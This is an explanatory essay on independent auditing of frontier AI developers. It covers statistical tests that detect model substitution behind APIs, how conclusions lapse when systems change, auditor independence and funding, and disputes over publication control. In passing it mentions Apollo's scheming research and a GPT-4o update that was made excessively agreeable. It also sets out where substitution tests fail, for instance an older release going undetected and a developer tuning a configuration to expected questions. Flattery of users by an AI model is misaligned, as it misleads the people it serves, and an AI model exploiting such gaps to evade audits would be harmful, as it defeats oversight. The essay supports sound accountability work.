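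| Disclaimer | So much evidence is missing that she can't reach a conclusion | The company withholds the access log |

One improper grant is enough for an adverse opinion on Claim B, but the auditor can still report that the other 399 were in order.

### Refused access and redactions

A developer that expects an adverse opinion may try to end the audit early. The contract should therefore let the auditor announce that she stopped, and why. A public refusal to conclude is useful in itself because readers can't mistake it for approval. For example, Apollo Research lists its February 2026 work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on its *Scheming research* page and states that it "declined to provide any formal assessment".

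When a developer refuses access, the report should state what the auditor asked for, the developer's reason for refusing and which conclusion the refusal affects. It should explain redactions in a similar way. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting the company correct factual errors and giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, suggests that an independent security expert decide which dangerous details to withhold. The public version would still contain the conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any serious disagreement. Using an independent expert seems better than leaving the decision to the auditor or the developer, though both would need to trust the expert.

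A company can influence a report without redacting anything. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions.

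Readers also need enough detail to judge the work. Guidance from Canada's AI Safety Institute, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to make an evaluation's quality and limits clear and to help others replicate it where feasible. For Claim A, publishing all 3,000 requests would make replication easy, but the developer could then train its next model on them. The auditor could instead publish the selection method and a few examples, and give the remaining requests to another auditor in confidence.

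### Checking which model customers use

The system behind a product name can change while the name stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within four days, without changing the model's name. Researchers who had tested GPT-4o shortly before could not tell whether their findings still applied. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) examined a code that OpenAI attaches to answers to indicate the configuration in use. In 69,600 observations over two months, none of the six model names they studied pointed to a stable configuration, not even those with a date that should have fixed the version.

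Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed an early statistical test for outsiders. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), they compare answers from a trusted copy of a model with answers from a provider's service. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where the characters match. It then calculates:

distance = average matches within the trusted answers + average matches within the provider's answers − 2 × average matches between the two groups

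Suppose the trusted copy answers "cat" and "car", and the provider's service answers "dog" and "dot". The two answers within each group have matching letters in two positions. Of the four pairs between the groups, only "cat" and "dot" share a letter in the same position, so the average is 0.25 matches. The distance is 2 + 2 − (2 × 0.25) = 3.5. For two samples from the same model, the distance would be close to zero on average. To find out whether chance could explain a large distance, the researchers can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate the distance each time.

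In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate for altered models was 77.4%. The researchers then tested 31 services that nine companies offered in the summer of 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models. Although they accepted either of two common levels of numerical precision as honest, 11 of the 31 services (35%) gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that the researchers shared nothing with any provider before publication.

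A difference does not prove cheating, because providers may store weights with fewer digits to save money or change how randomly the model chooses words. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) makes this point about all tests that rely only on a service's answers. Passing doesn't prove honesty either, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on unofficial resellers, warned that a pass applies only to the answers examined.

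Later methods aim to be cheaper or to catch a provider that substitutes another model only some of the time. In 2025, researchers proposed a test that ranks each answer from a service among 100 answers from a trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Three methods from 2026 take different approaches:

| Method | What the auditor compares | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
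| KBF | Answers to obscure factual questions, including mistakes that a model repeats | Flagged 7 of 28 services; about $0.67 per check of GPT-6 Astra |
| *One Token Is Enough* | How often a model gives each one-token answer to an everyday question | Designed to cost cents and to work on services that return only text |
| *API-TAIL* | How many answers would be very unlikely from the claimed model | Detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |

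*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that its method detected all 155 substitutions in a controlled test, with no false alarms among 16 honest comparisons. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) argues that providers would struggle to recognise its questions and treat them specially, because they look like ordinary use.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with honest differences directly. The auditor runs the claimed model herself and calculates how improbable each returned answer is. She converts this to a score:

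score = (improbability of the answer − expected improbability) ÷ standard deviation

If the expected value is 40, the standard deviation is 5 and the answer measures 58, the score is 3.6. Honest changes in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so she first adjusts for the shift. She then counts the scores above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings normally produce.

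*API-TAIL* compared its own test with the 2024 test and the ranking test, using 200 requests with one in ten answers coming from a substitute. The other two tests detected no substitution, although the researchers had adapted both for the purpose. *API-TAIL*'s test completely missed one substitute at that rate, which was the previous release of the same model, run on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. This is an important weakness because an older release is the kind of substitute a provider might use.

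Most of this research assumes a dishonest reseller and an honest copy for comparison. In an audit of Claim A, the developer is the possible cheat and also holds the only weights. The auditor therefore has to create a trusted reference first:

1. She records a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and a list of every instruction, tool, filter and setting.
2. She watches the developer load those weights on a machine that she can inspect, and collects reference answers.
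3. She sends the same requests from ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot connect to her.
4. She includes some dangerous requests, since a developer could send only those to a stricter model.
5. She repeats the comparison at unpredictable times.

The requests should not reveal who is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the evaluation group Transluce found models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees. The effect was small on average, but Claim A concerns small differences.

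Repeated tests also produce false alarms. If each weekly check has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 41%, so a single alarm should lead to a second test before anyone accuses the developer. No outside test can catch a developer that has tuned a new configuration to match the old one on every question the auditor is likely to ask. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest combining such tests with attestation from the developer's own hardware. Attestation has weaknesses too, but a developer would have to defeat both to cheat undetected.

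### Changes that end a conclusion

Claim B concerns last year's 400 grants, so nothing that happens this year can make it false, although new evidence might show that it was false all along. Claims A and C describe the current system and can stop being true overnight. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every conclusion list the conditions on which it depends and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For the invented developer, the rules might be:

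| Change | Effect | Review |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | Ends the conclusion on Claim A | Full test with new requests at each release |
| New standing instructions, tools or settings | Ends it, unless the auditor can show that refusals are unaffected | Daily automated check; full test after a significant change |
| A looser filter | Ends it | Full test before the change |
| A filter that only blocks more requests | Leaves it valid | Confirmation that every old block remains |
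| New access rules, accounts or copies of the weights | Ends the conclusion on Claim C | New analysis before each change |
| New approval policy | Leaves the conclusion about past grants valid | Monthly check of new grants; yearly review of the policy |
| New internal use of a model | Ends any conclusion about the whole company | Review before the use begins |
| Serious incident | Suspends every conclusion it casts doubt on | Immediate |

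*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar division in general terms, with periodic reviews of governance, extra reviews after major events and continuous monitoring of anything that changes quickly. The intervals in the table are a matter of judgement.

Strict expiry rules can make conclusions short-lived. If significant changes occur at random, once every ten days on average, the chance that a conclusion is still valid after 30 days is e⁻³, or about 5%. A full test requires grading 3,000 answers, which takes roughly 50 hours, so repeating it after each change would take more than 1,800 hours a year. The developer could help by grouping its changes into monthly releases.

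Between full tests, the auditor could send 100 new requests a day. If a change raised the failure rate to 1%, she would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure within three days. If the rate rose only to 0.2%, twice the limit in Claim A, she would need 15 days for the same chance. Daily monitoring would therefore catch a broken filter quickly but could miss a slight weakening for two weeks.

Some commercial schemes retest every three months. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, praises one that the accountants' body AICPA runs with AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company. Quarterly tests are better than annual ones, but they could still miss a change like the GPT-4o update, which was released and withdrawn in four days.

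### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

A careful opinion is of little use if the auditor needed to please the developer. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if an agency's employee refused to give a package the top rating. Government certification of the agencies did not prevent this. Scholl adds that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000. That is less than the estimated price of one AAL-2 audit.

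Scholl's argument is strong when developers both pay and choose their auditors. It is weaker if someone else chooses them, because a developer could not then switch to a more lenient firm. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. Anthropic named Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture, as the first to work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's choices included Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

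Many evaluators are nonprofits, but they still need funding. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. This would make each auditor less dependent on a single client, but the industry as a whole could still punish a critical auditor unless outsiders controlled the fund.

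Auditors who work inside a company for months may also grow too friendly with its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also runs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Rotating the auditors might preserve that access while limiting the friendships, but each new auditor would need training.

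### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon called for "editorial independence". But on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed.

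Anthropic said Reuters' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw was stricter and barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

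More than 200 researchers signed a public letter from evaluators that called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The October and November agreements met some of these demands, most clearly by giving METR the right to publish its findings on Anthropic without approval.

Anthropic's distinction is justified on practical grounds, since a new evaluator may not know which details would help an attacker. But new evaluators also have the most to lose from a dispute, and readers cannot tell whether a company's approval changed the report. Every report should state whether the developer could have blocked its publication.

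Retaliation against employees can also weaken an audit. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired told CNBC they believed they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, a confidential channel to auditors, with written rules on what staff may share, would make other employees less likely to stay silent.

### Who checks the auditor

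AI auditors have been trying to organise for several years. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reports the launch of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which planned a code of conduct, training and eventually certification. Some of its founders ran audit firms and so had a commercial interest in the rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has since produced AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A shared standard can help a small evaluator refuse bad terms if the developer expects other evaluators to refuse them too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) offers technical guidance on tests that a program scores.

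None of this amounts to enforcement, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with different certificates for different specialities, and a separate nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Government would approve the body's standards. The paper also proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce, the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions, all of which could gain work or influence from more auditing. That is a reason to examine the proposal closely, though stricter rules on independence would also restrict some of those organisations.

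The paper's proposed waiting periods for people who move between auditor and developer could be hard to arrange in such a small field. By the time Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) published *Trust but Verify*, which urges California to strengthen its system for assessing frontier AI, one of the report's writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Such moves are legal and common, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it.

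Accreditation should also test whether auditors can find problems, because a firm may satisfy every rule on independence and still be incompetent. The accrediting body could give each applicant several models, some with planted flaws and some without, and access records containing a few forged approvals. It could also pay a second team to repeat a random sample of real audits. If the team repeated one audit in ten, an auditor who cut corners on every job would have a 65% chance of being checked at least once in ten jobs.
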